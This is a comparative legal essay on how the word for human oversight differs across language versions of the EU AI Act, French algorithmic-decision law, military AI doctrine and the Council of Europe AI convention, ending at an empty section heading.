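German has separate nouns for much of what French calls *contrôle*. In the German text of the Act, *Aufsicht* is the overseer's task, and the measures that support it are *Aufsichtsmaßnahmen* (supervision measures). *Überwachung* is monitoring of the system's operation, which the overseer does under Article 14(4)(a) and the deployer does under Article 26(5). *Kontrolle* appears mostly where the English text has "control", for instance in the passages on logs, design and social control.

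The choice of word does not depend on whether the text is describing an employee or a regulator. In German, the data protection regulators are *Aufsichtsbehörden*, which contains the noun used for the overseer, *Aufsicht*, but the authorities that police the market for AI systems are *Marktüberwachungsbehörden* (market monitoring authorities). Article 26(10) mentions both kinds of authority in the same subparagraph. A town hall that assesses its benefits software under Article 27 describes its *Aufsicht* and then sends the result to a *Marktüberwachungsbehörde*. The French text also mixes its terms, using *surveillance* for the market authorities and *contrôle* for both the overseer and the data protection regulator.

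*Überwachung* also has an unpleasant sense, as in Recital 32's "Gefühl der ständigen Überwachung", the feeling of constant surveillance that facial recognition in public places can create. This may be one reason to prefer *Aufsicht* in a heading meant to reassure people, although the Act does not explain the choice.

Germans who advise companies on the Act seem to distinguish the three words easily. In a newsletter, the compliance firm DZ-CP uses *Kontrolle* for checking the AI's results, recommends appointing competent *Aufsichtspersonen* (supervisors), and lists *laufende Überwachung* (continuous monitoring) as a further task. A single newsletter is little evidence of how common this usage is.

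#### The duty to supervise a child, an animal or a workforce

To a German lawyer, *Aufsicht* suggests responsibility for something that acts on its own and may hurt other people, typically a child. Under section 832 of the German Civil Code, a person with a legal duty to supervise a minor must pay for damage that the child unlawfully causes to others. The supervisor is not liable if they show that they supervised properly, or that proper supervision would not have prevented the damage. Most German parents know the word for this duty, *Aufsichtspflicht*.

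A German parent's duty of *Aufsicht* over a child includes stepping in when necessary. A father who watches his son light matches in a neighbour's barn and does nothing has monitored the boy but failed in this duty. *Aufsicht* does not require him to decide everything the child does, and German courts expect closer supervision of a four-year-old, or of a child who has played with fire before, than of a sensible teenager. Article 14(3) of the AI Act has a similar sliding scale for oversight measures.

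The next section of the Code applies the idea to animals. The keeper of a working animal, such as a farmer with a herd of cows, is not liable for the damage it does if the keeper took proper care in its *Beaufsichtigung* (supervision), the noun form of the verb in the German text of Article 14(1).

Section 130 of Germany's Act on Regulatory Offences also imposes a supervisory duty on business owners. An owner can be fined for failing to take the *Aufsichtsmaßnahmen* (supervisory measures) that would have prevented certain offences in the firm or made them much harder. These measures include appointing supervisors, choosing them carefully and monitoring them. They closely resemble the deployer's duties under Article 26(2) of the AI Act, including in their vocabulary.

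Reading these German rules into the Act would be a mistake, because an EU regulation must mean the same thing in every member state, and a Spanish deployer has no reason to know about section 832. But to a German lawyer, *Aufsicht* implies a duty to act and liability for not acting. This is evidence against the idea that the German version demands less than the French because "supervision" sounds milder than "control".

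*Aufsicht* also has an upper limit. Large German companies have an *Aufsichtsrat* (supervisory board), which monitors the management and must approve certain types of transaction, but German company law forbids handing the management of the company over to it. The board's power is fairly close to that of an Article 14 overseer, which is mainly a power to refuse. It is also much more than the Irish fund directors in Cullen and Brennan's interviews thought they had.

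*Kontrolle* came into German from French and has the same ambiguity. A *Passkontrolle* is a passport check, while a driver who has a car *unter Kontrolle* has power over it. Lawyers often use the word to mean checking against a standard, as in *Normenkontrolle*, a court's review of whether a legal rule is valid. *Menschliche Kontrolle* would have been a closer match for *contrôle humain* than *menschliche Aufsicht*, but it would have lost the sense of continuing responsibility.

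#### What German scholars ask about Article 14

Providers cannot work out what to build from the familiar word *Aufsicht* alone. TU Dresden's *Neue Veröffentlichung: Menschliche Aufsicht in der KI-VO* (2024) announces an article by Sven Hetmank and Philip Meinel in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Recht*. They critically examine how far Article 14 offers clear and comprehensible requirements for putting human oversight into practice, and what difficulties this creates for providers and deployers. The announcement describes *menschliche Aufsicht* as an instrument for minimising risk, which fits the word's preventive sense in liability law.

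Griesel and Matschak (2025) had raised a similar doubt about the Commission's original proposal in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*. They note that concepts of human oversight allow for different degrees of intervention and that no uniform standard has emerged. If so, the choice between *Aufsicht* and *Kontrolle* in the heading could not have settled how much an overseer must be able to do, which depends on the list in paragraph 4.

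### Verbs that differ further down

The lists in paragraph 4 correspond point by point, but a few of the verbs do not quite match. Some of these differences are larger than the one in the heading.

The English text of point (d) lets the overseer "disregard, override or reverse" the system's output. The French verbs are *ignorer* (ignore), *remplacer* (replace) and *inverser* (turn round). The German ones are *außer Acht lassen* (disregard), *außer Kraft setzen* (deprive of effect) and *rückgängig machen* (undo). If software recommends rejecting a student's application, an overseer in France can replace the rejection with an offer, assuming *remplacer* has its normal meaning. An overseer in Germany can cancel the rejection, but somebody still has to decide whether to admit the student.

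The English "override" could mean either cancelling a result or replacing it. A provider that builds a "cancel" button, but no way to enter a different result, has followed the German verbs more closely than the French. The provider might reply that all three versions join the verbs with "or", so a system need not offer every option. That is a decent argument, but the French text still seems to give the overseer slightly more power to direct the outcome, because of *remplacer* rather than *contrôle*.

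Point (a) is more demanding in German. In the English text, overseers must be able to monitor the system with a view to "detecting and addressing" anomalies. French has *traiter* (to deal with), which is about as loose as "address", but German has *Beheben*, which means remedying or fixing. A nurse who notices odd readings from a diagnostic system can address the problem by ignoring them and calling the supplier, but it is harder to say that the nurse has remedied anything. A court would probably not expect nurses to repair software, but the German version still has the most demanding verb, even though its heading sounds the mildest.

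The language versions also differ in two smaller ways. Point (b), on automation bias, requires in English and German that the overseer be able to "remain" aware of the bias (*bewusst bleiben*), while the French requires only that they be able to "be aware" of it (*avoir conscience*). The English and German wording fits the problem better, since people's attention tends to fade after months without an error. Article 26(2) requires overseers to have "authority" in English and *autorité* in French, but the German term is *Befugnis*, a formal power or authorisation. A senior doctor may have plenty of authority on a ward but no *Befugnis* to switch off the hospital's triage software, so under the German wording the hospital would do well to put that permission in writing.

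### Seven versions compared

The table below adds the Dutch, Spanish, Italian and Polish versions. For each version, it gives the heading of Article 14 and the main verb or noun of paragraph 1, with verbs in the infinitive.

| Version | Heading | Literal gloss | Paragraph 1 | Literal gloss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Human oversight | – | oversee | – |
| French | Contrôle humain | human check, or human control | contrôle effectif (a noun) | actual or effective check or control |
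| German | Menschliche Aufsicht | human supervision | beaufsichtigen | to supervise |
| Dutch | Menselijk toezicht | human supervision | toezicht uitoefenen | to exercise supervision |
| Spanish | Supervisión humana | human supervision | vigilar | to watch over |
| Italian | Sorveglianza umana | human watching-over | supervisionare | to supervise |
| Polish | Nadzór ze strony człowieka | supervision on the part of a human | nadzorować | to supervise |

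The French heading, *contrôle*, comes from a word for a register, while the other six come from words for seeing or keeping watch. "Oversight", *supervisión* and *nadzór* each combine "over" with a word for sight, *Aufsicht* and *toezicht* end in a word for sight, and *sorveglianza* is related to "vigil". This difference helps explain why the French heading makes foreign readers hesitate and the others do not, although etymology is poor evidence of what a law means.

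The Spanish and Italian versions lean furthest towards watching. The Spanish version uses the word for supervision in the heading and the verb for watching in paragraph 1, and the Italian version does the reverse. The drafters would hardly have switched between the two ideas within a single article if they had seen an important legal difference between them.

Italian scholars also switch between terms. Pellizzone discusses Article 14 from the standpoint of constitutional law and quotes the requirement that people can "efficacemente" (effectively) supervise systems. Most of the chapter's headings use *sorveglianza umana* for this duty, but the last uses *supervisione umana*. Zorzi (2025) uses *sorveglianza* in the Italian title, *La sorveglianza umana sull'"alto rischio" nel Regolamento UE 2024/1689*, and "human supervision" in the English abstract.

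Spain's regulator, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA), has published a guide to Article 14 that calls its subject *vigilancia humana* (human watching). The agency thus uses *supervisión* in its own name and *vigilancia* for oversight by the people who use the system. This separates institutional from operator-level oversight quite neatly, but it departs from the heading of the Spanish law.

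Dutch also leans towards watching, though less than Spanish or Italian. *Toezicht* is the normal word for what regulators do, and a regulator is a *toezichthouder*, a holder of supervision. A Dutch lawyer would expect a *toezichthouder* to gather information and judge it, and would tend to use a different word, *handhaving* (enforcement), for what follows if the judgement is bad. English and German fall between watching and power, with *Aufsicht* closer to power because of the duty to step in.

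The Polish word *nadzór* tends to imply more power than its gloss suggests. Polish administrative lawyers commonly distinguish it from *kontrola*, which means examining a situation and comparing it with what it should be. *Nadzór* includes this and also the power to intervene with binding effect. The Polish article *Iluzja kontroli* ("The Illusion of Control") similarly ranks *nadzór* above *kontrola* when it asks whether a human presence ensures effective *nadzór* or leaves only a *kontrola* that exists on paper.

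The French word *contrôle* can mean power over the system or a check on it. It is the strongest of the seven headings in the first sense and may be the weakest in the second, because an inspector can approve the paperwork and leave, whereas even *vigilar* implies that someone keeps watching. The list of powers in paragraph 4 of the French text rules out the weak reading, but its limits make the strongest one doubtful too.

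In English, "control" usually implies more power than "oversight", but in Polish administrative law *kontrola* implies less than *nadzór*. A Polish official who translates "human control" as *kontrola* may therefore be offering only an inspection. To include the power to intervene, the official would need *nadzór*, the word used in the Polish text of Article 14.

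## The French word maîtrise

French, like Polish, has two words where English often uses only "control". The second French word is *maîtrise*, which can mean either power over something or skill in it. It comes from *maître*, which can mean a master or a schoolteacher. Firefighters *maîtrisent* a blaze when they bring it under control, and a student who speaks Spanish well has a good *maîtrise* of the language. The nearest English word is "command", since an officer can have command of a regiment or of German.

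*Contrôle* does not imply this kind of skill. A customs officer can carry out a *contrôle* on a lorry without being able to drive it. A French speaker might therefore expect a law that requires *maîtrise* to demand more than one that requires *contrôle*. French legal texts only partly support this expectation, because *maîtrise* means mostly skill in some of them and mostly power in others.

### AI literacy in Article 4

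The French version of the AI Act uses *maîtrise de l'IA* for what the English version calls "AI literacy" and the German *KI-Kompetenz* (AI competence). Article 3(56) of the European Union's *Règlement (UE) 2024/1689* (2024) defines it as "les compétences, les connaissances et la compréhension" (the skills, knowledge and understanding) that people need to deploy AI systems in an informed way and to be aware of the opportunities, risks and possible harm. A person can have *maîtrise* in this sense without any power over a system, as would a retired engineer who understands a hospital's triage software but can no longer log in to it.

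Article 4 of the Act has applied since February 2025 and covers all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. In its original form, it required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as possible, "un niveau suffisant de maîtrise de l'IA" (a sufficient level of AI literacy) among their staff and others who operate AI systems for them.

The Digital Omnibus weakened this duty. Under the new Article 4 in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), providers and deployers must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. According to Recital 8, strict obligations did not suit every kind of company and particularly burdened smaller ones. The Commission must publish practical examples of compliance, and both it and the member states must support companies' efforts. The change took effect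 when the Omnibus entered into force, on 27 July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Suppose a recruitment agency sends its staff on a decent course and half of them learn nothing. Under the old Article 4, an authority could have argued that their level was not sufficient, although the agency could have replied that it had done its best. Under the new Article 4, the agency has probably complied. But the Omnibus did not change Article 26(2), so from December 2027 the people who oversee the agency's high-risk systems must still have the necessary competence. Under Recital 91, that competence includes "an adequate level of AI literacy", so in French terms the people who carry out *contrôle humain* need some *maîtrise*.

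The French wording of the new Article 4 is easy to misread. The June 2026 French text of the European Union's *Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil modifiant les règlements (UE) 2024/1689* (2026) says that companies need not guarantee "un niveau spécifique de maîtrise de l'IA par un individu". A reader who translated *maîtrise* as "control" would wrongly conclude that the EU no longer requires companies to keep their AI under control.

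Even French lawyers can connect *maîtrise* with control. In *Article 4 du Règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle*, an article for the law firm Lexing, Walle (2024) describes *maîtrise de l'IA* as establishing the requirements for effective human supervision and intervention, and devotes a section to "supervision et contrôle humains". Article 4 of the regulation mentions neither supervision nor intervention. Those duties are in Articles 14 and 26 and apply only to high-risk systems. One article by one practitioner is weak evidence, but a reader of the English version would be less likely to connect Article 4 with control, because "literacy" does not suggest the ability to stop a system.

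### Attacks on AI systems in Article 15(5)

In Article 15(5) of the Act, the verb *maîtriser* refers to power over something, in this case attacks on high-risk AI systems, such as tampering with the data from which a system learns. The English version requires technical solutions to include, where appropriate, measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" these attacks. The French version ends the list with "maîtriser les attaques", which means to bring the attacks under control.

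The French is clearer than the English here. "Control for" is usually a statistical phrase meaning to allow for something's influence on a result. A system that controlled for an attack in this sense might keep working correctly while the attack continued, whereas *maîtriser* suggests that the attack has been contained. The difference is unlikely to matter, though, because the same list requires measures to resolve attacks.

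The exact wording of this sentence is also unreliable. The English mentions "model evasion", which means feeding a system inputs that trick it into making mistakes, but the French has "invasion de modèle". The translator seems to have mistaken "evasion" for "invasion".

In Article 15(5), the verb *maîtriser* refers to power and does not require any person to understand anything, because the measures are technical and software could carry them out alone. The Act uses the noun *maîtrise* differently, to mean understanding without power.

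### Administrative decisions made by algorithm

French data protection law requires both power and understanding. In 2018, France revised its main data protection statute, the law of 6 January 1978 on computing, files and freedoms, to fit the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The revision allowed public authorities, under certain conditions, to make more decisions about individuals by algorithm alone, such as decisions on a tax or a benefit.

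One of these conditions, now in Article 47, requires the *responsable de traitement*, the body responsible for the processing, to ensure "la maîtrise du traitement algorithmique et de ses évolutions" (command of the algorithmic processing and of how it changes). The stated purpose is to be able to explain to the person concerned, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the processing was applied to them.

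A group of senators challenged the revision before the Constitutional Council, the French court that reviews whether laws are constitutional. They argued, among other things, that self-learning algorithms can revise the rules they apply, so an authority that used one could not know which rules it had based a decision on.

In decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, the Constitutional Council upheld the provision but held that the requirement of *maîtrise* prohibits an authority from basing an individual administrative decision solely on an algorithm that can itself revise the rules it applies "sans le contrôle et la validation du responsable du traitement" (without the *contrôle* and validation of the body responsible for the processing).

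The Constitutional Council used *maîtrise* and *contrôle* to mean different things. *Maîtrise* is the condition that the authority must be in, and *contrôle*, together with validation, is how the authority stays in it. For example, a benefits office can still say which rules decided a claim if it checks and approves each new rule its software proposes before the software applies it, but not if the software adopts new rules overnight without approval.

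The prohibition does not apply to banks or other private companies, or to software that only advises an official who then makes a real decision. It also does not rule out machine learning altogether, since an authority could train and test a system, then use it without letting it learn further.

The requirement of *maîtrise* goes further than the prohibition on systems that revise their own rules. A large neural network may stop learning once an authority installs it, which satisfies the prohibition, yet its results may still be impossible to explain in detail. The authority would then lack the *maîtrise* that Article 47 requires, even if it could switch the network off at any time and check its results against past decisions. This is an inference from the wording of Article 47, and the Constitutional Council did not decide the point.

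### The 2018 charter on AI in courts

In December 2018, the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice, a Council of Europe body unconnected with the EU's Commission, adopted a non-binding ethical charter on the use of AI in judicial systems. Its fifth and last principle is called "under user control" in English and "maîtrise par l'utilisateur" (command by the user) in French.

The French drafters had a good reason to use *maîtrise* here instead of *contrôle*, although the charter does not give one. *Maîtrise* avoids two problems. "Contrôle par l'utilisateur" would sound like an inspection by the user, and "sous le contrôle de l'utilisateur" could mean merely that the user supervises.

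The principle concerns both professionals and the people whose cases are before the courts. A judge should be able to go back to the decisions and data behind a result at any time, and should not be bound by the result. If software suggested €20,000 for a back injury, the judge could look at the earlier awards behind that figure and decide that this claimant's case was worse. A claimant should be told, in clear language, whether the result is binding, what other options there are, and that they have a right to legal advice and to go to court. The charter also recommends computer literacy programmes for users, and in this respect the principle resembles Article 4 of the AI Act.

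In the French text, the user should be "maître de ses choix", master of their own choices, but does not need *maîtrise* of the software itself. A judge who cannot explain how the software arrived at €20,000, but who reads the file and awards €35,000, is still master of that choice. The charter thus requires less understanding than Article 47, under which an authority must be able to explain how the processing worked in the particular case.

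### Weapons under human maîtrise

The French defence ethics committee, which advises the minister for the armed forces, used *maîtrise* to distinguish weapons that France may use from weapons that it should refuse. In its *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021), the committee calls the acceptable weapons SALIA, for *systèmes d'armes létaux intégrant de l'autonomie* (lethal weapon systems that incorporate autonomy), which remain "sous maîtrise de l'humain" (under human command). It calls the unacceptable ones SALA, for *systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes* (lethal autonomous weapon systems).

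The committee defines a SALA as a system whose programming allows it to change its own operating rules beyond a fixed framework of use, especially the rules on engaging targets, and to compute a decision to act without an "appréciation de situation" by the command. That term means the reasoning by which a commander weighs all the relevant factors and decides how to carry out a mission.

A SALIA can also perform critical functions, including identifying and engaging targets. The command may assign it these tasks after assessing the situation, on the command's own responsibility, and only under certain conditions and within limits of time and space. A SALIA must have technical guarantees or built-in features that prevent failures and hijacking and keep the command from giving up its powers to assess the situation and receive reports.

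Under these definitions, a drone that may attack tanks in a certain valley for the next four hours could be a SALIA. If its programming allowed it to move on to the next valley, or to add lorries to its list of targets, without anyone assessing the situation, it would be a SALA.

A weapon can be under *maîtrise* in this sense without a person approving each shot. The committee mentions the American Phalanx gun, which detects, classifies and fires at threats to a warship without human intervention once in service. The committee does not say whether Phalanx is a SALIA, but it describes such systems as working within a limited framework set in advance, so they look much closer to a SALIA than to a SALA. It recommends an emergency off switch for a SALIA only "si c'est opportun" (if appropriate), which is no firmer than the AI Act's requirement of a stop button.

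The committee and the Constitutional Council have much the same objection. For both, a system falls outside human *maîtrise* if it rewrites its own rules without human approval, whether it is used in a town hall or on a battlefield. Both allow rules to change if the people responsible validate the change. The Constitutional Council requires *contrôle* and validation, and the committee recommends that the chain of command explicitly validate any new framework of use for a SALIA, however urgent the situation. The committee would also allow a system to learn during a mission, under conditions that the armed forces would have to define.

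A French authority that refuses someone a housing benefit using only an algorithm must be able to explain more than the committee's definition of a SALIA requires of an army that uses one. The definition does not require anyone to be able to explain why the system chose a particular target, although the committee notes that the results of machine learning are sometimes hard to explain and that this could lead to some distrust of a system. Soldiers also have duties under the law of armed conflict, which the definition does not replace.

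The committee's opinion is advisory, although the French government had already renounced SALA. The English name that the committee suggests for SALIA, "Partially Autonomous Lethal Weapon Systems", also omits *maîtrise*.

#### France's submission to the UN

France mostly used *contrôle* rather than *maîtrise* when it wrote to the United Nations about military AI in 2025. The *Contribution FR rapport SGNU A/RES/79/239* calls for "un contrôle humain approprié" (appropriate human control) and a responsible chain of command. It also cites a declaration from that year's Paris AI summit, whose 28 supporting countries undertook not to let an autonomous weapon make life-and-death decisions while operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command.

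France's submission uses *maîtriser* when it discusses training. Commanders and staff must learn to "maitriser ces systèmes" (master these systems), which includes noticing when an AI function has become degraded, corrupted or inadequate and they need to take over. Here *maîtrise* is the skill people need to put the principle of *contrôle* into practice. The AI Act uses the two words in the same way, with *contrôle humain* in Article 14 and *maîtrise de l'IA* in Article 4.

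The submission also uses both words for what English calls "control" of weapons. It calls arms control, in which states agree to limit their arsenals, *maîtrise des armements*. But when France suggests using AI to catch illegal shipments, it uses the verb *contrôler*, because that work consists of checking exports.

One likely reason the vocabulary has changed since 2021 is that the audience was different. The ethics committee was writing for a French minister, while the submission was for diplomats who already knew the phrase "human control", and *contrôle humain* is the obvious French equivalent. The new term does not seem to set a lower standard, because the submission uses it to include the ability to think critically about what an AI system reports and to disregard it if necessary.

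### Whether maîtrise demands more than contrôle

A person can have *contrôle* of a system without understanding it. For example, a bank manager may be able to switch off the lending software, and may check every week that its approval rate looks normal, without knowing why it turns anyone down. In ordinary French the manager has *contrôle* in both senses, power and checking, but few people would say that the manager has *maîtrise* of the software.

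French law would not accept this where a public authority decides by algorithm alone, because Article 47 requires the authority to be able to explain the processing in detail. It would also not accept this in most cases involving high-risk systems under the AI Act, because Article 14(4)(a) makes understanding part of *contrôle humain*. Overseers must be able to "comprendre correctement" (properly understand) the system's relevant capacities and limits.

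Article 47 requires a fuller understanding of the system than Article 14(4)(a) of the AI Act. An official who knows that a benefits system is unreliable for self-employed applicants, and therefore checks those cases more carefully, may well satisfy Article 14(4)(a). But if the authority lets the system decide alone and a self-employed applicant asks why it refused their claim, saying that the system is often wrong about self-employed people does not provide the detailed explanation that Article 47 requires. The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but in a separate provision from the one on *contrôle humain*.

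One objection is that drafters often use *contrôle* and *maîtrise* as synonyms. French drivers who skid off the road have lost either the *contrôle* or the *maîtrise* of their car, and neither word implies anything about whether they understood the engine. The defence ethics committee also uses the words loosely. It discusses "risques à maîtriser" (risks to be brought under control) and then recommends "contrôle des risques" (risk control) as the remedy. In a single paragraph about human *contrôle* over weapons, it warns of a "perte de maîtrise" (loss of command) of the situation. In France's 2019 position at the Geneva weapons talks, as the committee reports it, a SALA is a system that uses lethal force without any form of human "contrôle ou de supervision" (control or supervision), whereas the committee itself uses *maîtrise* to draw the same distinction.

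The committee also lists operators' ability "à comprendre et à maîtriser les systèmes" (to understand and master the systems) among its concerns. The separate mention of understanding suggests that *maîtriser* does not always include it, although lawyers and officials often use redundant wording.

As the reply says, the words are interchangeable in much official French, but not everywhere. No translator would use *contrôle de l'IA* for "AI literacy" or *maîtrise d'identité* for an identity check. Swapping them in the Constitutional Council's decision would also blur the difference between the state an authority must be in and the check that keeps it there.

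A better objection is that the word itself adds little to the legal obligation. If the French parliament had written *contrôle* in Article 47 and kept the rest of the sentence, authorities would still have to be able to explain their decisions in detail, and it is hard to see how they could do that without understanding the algorithm. The purpose stated after *maîtrise* is the demanding part of the sentence. Similarly, *contrôle humain* in the AI Act includes understanding because paragraph 4 lists it.

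The choice of word matters more where the text does not specify what people must be able to do, as would be the case if "sous maîtrise de l'humain" stood alone. A French officer could reasonably argue that a crew lacks *maîtrise* of a weapon if they can stop it but cannot predict what it will do. The same argument would be harder to make from *contrôle*, since a crew with a working off switch has at least some *contrôle*.

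## Oversight and contrôle in the Council of Europe convention on AI

The French version of the Framework Convention on AI uses *maîtrise* only for digital skills, in the phrase "maîtrise du numérique" ("digital literacy" in the English version) in the preamble and Article 20. It uses *contrôle* for two different oversight duties, in Article 8 on the requirements that apply to AI systems and in Article 26 on the bodies that check whether a state is meeting its obligations under the convention. The English version has the same ambiguity because it uses "oversight" for both.

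The table compares the two articles in the bilingual text of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024), which opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024.

| Provision | English | French | Literal gloss of the French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 8, heading | Transparency and oversight | Transparence et contrôle | transparency and checking, or control |
| Article 8, what must be in place | adequate transparency and oversight requirements tailored to the specific contexts and risks | exigences de transparence et de contrôle adaptées aux contextes et aux risques spécifiques | requirements of transparency and *contrôle* adapted to the specific contexts and risks |
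| Article 26, heading | Effective oversight mechanisms | Mécanismes de contrôle effectifs | effective, or actual, mechanisms of *contrôle* |
| Article 26(1), what the mechanisms do | oversee compliance | contrôle du respect des obligations | checking of respect for the obligations |
| Article 26(2), the first thing they need | powers | compétences | powers, or skills |

In Article 26, *contrôle* plainly means checking, because the text specifies what the mechanisms check. In Article 8 the noun stands alone, so it could mean inspection, supervision or power over a system. Neither the English nor the French text of Article 8 has the adjective "human", which in the AI Act separates the overseer's job from the regulator's. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* reproduces a December 2023 draft in which one option for the preamble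 mentioned "human agency and oversight", but the final preamble omits the phrase.

The English text of Article 8 calls for "adequate" requirements, and the French has no separate word for this. Suppose a city uses software to pick out families for child protection visits and must have it audited once a year. Someone relying on the English could accept that the rule is tailored to the software and still object that one audit a year is inadequate. The French makes that objection only slightly harder, because *adapté* can mean "suitable" as well as "tailored". That may be why the drafters left out *adéquat*, which they use in other articles. The Committee of Ministers corrected the French text in April 2025. Compared with the earlier version, *Convention-cadre du Conseil de l'Europe sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2024), the corrected text rewords the end of Article 8 but does not add *adéquat*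 or replace *contrôle*.

Readers could also misread *compétences* in Article 26(2). The word means skills in the AI Act's definition of AI literacy, but it often means legal powers in French public law. The convention's explanatory report uses the unambiguous *pouvoirs* in the corresponding passage. A panel of skilled engineers with no right to see records would therefore not satisfy the French text.

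Article 26 is further evidence against reading *effectif* as merely "actual". It requires the mechanisms to be *effectifs* and able to do their work *efficacement*, where the English has "effective" and "effectively".

### How the explanatory report defines oversight

The Council of Europe publishes its treaties with a commentary called an explanatory report. The one for this convention includes a warning that it is not an authoritative interpretation, though it may help readers understand the text.

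The Council of Europe's English report (2024) defines oversight as "mechanisms, processes, and frameworks designed to monitor, evaluate, and guide activities" in the lifecycle of AI systems, which runs from design to retirement. The Council of Europe's *Rapport explicatif* (2024) defines *contrôle* in closely matching terms, as "mécanismes, processus et cadres conçus pour surveiller, évaluer et orienter" those activities.

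Oversight in the convention is far broader than human oversight in the AI Act. The report's examples include laws, ethical guidelines, audits, tools for detecting bias, data protection authorities, consumer protection agencies, public consultations and education programmes. They do not include a person who can stop a system, though the report mentions human oversight two paragraphs later. "Guide" and *orienter* imply some influence over what happens, but not the power to halt a system.

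The French report does not use *contrôle* consistently. The paragraph that defines the term uses "organes et comités de surveillance" for oversight bodies, "autorités de supervision sectorielles" for sectoral supervisory authorities, and "contrôle continu" for "continuous monitoring". The commentary on Article 26 uses both *contrôle* and *surveillance* for "oversight". Under Article 7, on human dignity and autonomy, *contrôle* refers to the power that individuals should have over the use and impact of AI in their lives. This inconsistency would make it hard to base a legal argument on the choice of *contrôle* over *surveillance*.

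The two reports differ in substance at one point, where both encourage states to ensure that people can oversee AI systems effectively. The English refers to "effective and reliable oversight mechanisms, including human oversight", so human oversight is one kind among several, while the French mentions only "mécanismes de contrôle humain" (mechanisms of human *contrôle*). The French definition two paragraphs earlier covers the same regulators and audits as the English one, but someone who had only the French version might wrongly conclude from this sentence that Article 8 is mainly about people who watch over individual systems. In both languages, the sentence is only an encouragement, and the report is not binding.

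### Whether one arrangement can satisfy both articles

A government short of money might set up an AI inspectorate and claim that it has complied with both articles. The claim would have some support, because *contrôle* often means inspection, the explanatory report lists supervisory authorities as a form of oversight, and Article 8 does not mention a human operator.

The text suggests fairly strongly that an inspectorate alone does not satisfy Article 8. The article calls for "requirements" (*exigences*), and an inspectorate is a body. Inspectors who find that nobody monitors a hospital's triage software need a rule that says somebody should. The requirements must also suit the specific context and risk, which having an inspectorate does not guarantee, and Article 8 demands transparency as well. If an inspectorate were enough, the word "oversight" in Article 8 would add almost nothing to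 Article 26. The explanatory report rules out that reading in both languages, since it describes the principle in Article 8 as "more general and thus different" from the duty in Article 26.

The government could still satisfy Article 8 without putting a human overseer in charge of every system. It might have the inspectorate enforce rules such as regular audits of software that sorts job applications and stricter testing of software used in asylum cases. Where a system can do serious harm before the next audit, the article's reference to risks supports a decent argument for having someone who can step in immediately. But this is an inference from general wording, since Article 8, unlike the AI Act, does not list what an overseer must be able to do.

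The opposite argument, that human review of an AI system satisfies Article 26, is much weaker. Suppose a benefits office has clerks review each refusal its software proposes, and the government presents these clerks as its mechanism under Article 26. The clerks oversee a system, whereas Article 26 requires someone to oversee compliance with the convention, including the state's own compliance. A clerk whose manager bought the software also lacks the independence and impartiality required by Article 26(2), which the explanatory report explains as sufficient distance from the relevant actors in the executive and the legislature.

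The closest a government could come to overseeing itself is through an internal unit. The convention's explanatory report accepts "oversight functions embedded within particular government bodies" that assess or supervise AI, as long as they are functionally independent. Such a unit could belong to the ministry it oversees, but it would have to be free to find that the ministry was breaking the rules.

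None of these replies depends on whether the English or French text is used. "Requirements" and *exigences* have the same effect in Article 8, as do "compliance" and *respect* in Article 26.

### How much the convention leaves to each state

Two states that agree on what "oversight" means could still have very different rules. Under Article 1(2), each party chooses "appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures" and adjusts them to how severe and likely the harm is. Most of the duties are to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a state may decide that its existing law is enough. According to the Council of Europe's English report, the measures can include guidance, circulars and other steps that are not legally binding. The report describes the principles in the chapter containing Article 8 as "purposefully drafted at a high level of generality".

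Parties have the most discretion over private companies. Article 3(1)(a) requires each party to apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, Article 3(1)(b) requires it only to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. Each party must declare whether it will do this by applying Chapters II to VI, which include Article 8, or by taking "other appropriate measures". The explanatory report allows these measures to be administrative or voluntary, although the obligation to address the risks is binding.

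Norway has declared that it will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors, while Ukraine has declared that it will take other appropriate measures. Both declarations appear in Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database. If both countries ratify, a bank in Oslo that uses software to decide on loans will come under Article 8, while a bank in Kyiv with the same software might have only a voluntary code to follow. This gap is much larger than any between "oversight" and *contrôle*, and it exists even though both declarations are available in English.

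Article 26 is harder to avoid because it is in Chapter VII. A state that chooses "other appropriate measures" does not have to apply Article 8 to ordinary companies, but it still needs an independent mechanism to oversee compliance with all its obligations under the convention, including the obligation to address risks from companies. Ukraine's mechanism would therefore have to assess whether the voluntary code was addressing those risks.

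The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly unanimously approved the draft convention in April 2024 but regretted the imbalance between the public and private sectors, according to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour*. Under the explanatory report, states that do not apply the principles to companies are expected to develop their approach over time. They can amend their declarations at any time.

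States also do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, and national defence is outside its scope.

The convention sets up no court that could narrow the meaning of its text, and parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. Each party must report on what it has done within two years of joining. The parties' representatives will meet in a Conference of the Parties, which can recommend how to interpret the text. Its recommendations will not be binding, but according to the explanatory report, parties are expected to take them into account in good faith. A recommendation that Article 8 includes human oversight of asylum software, for example, would settle more than comparing the English and French versions can.

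Article 8 might also have an effect through other treaties. Stoyanova argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the convention's principles, including oversight, can guide the development of human rights standards. If courts accept this argument, the oversight principle could matter in a privacy or discrimination case even where a state has done little to implement it.

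### Signatures and ratifications

The convention is not yet in force. As of 23 October 2026, Overheid.nl listed 21 signatories, most recently Albania in June. The signatories include the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Japan, Ukraine and Switzerland. None of the EU's 27 member states has signed separately.

Only the EU had ratified by then, on 15 May 2026, so the convention still needed at least four more ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states. If the last required ratification came on 10 January 2027, for example, the convention would enter into force on 1 May 2027.

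### How the EU will apply the convention

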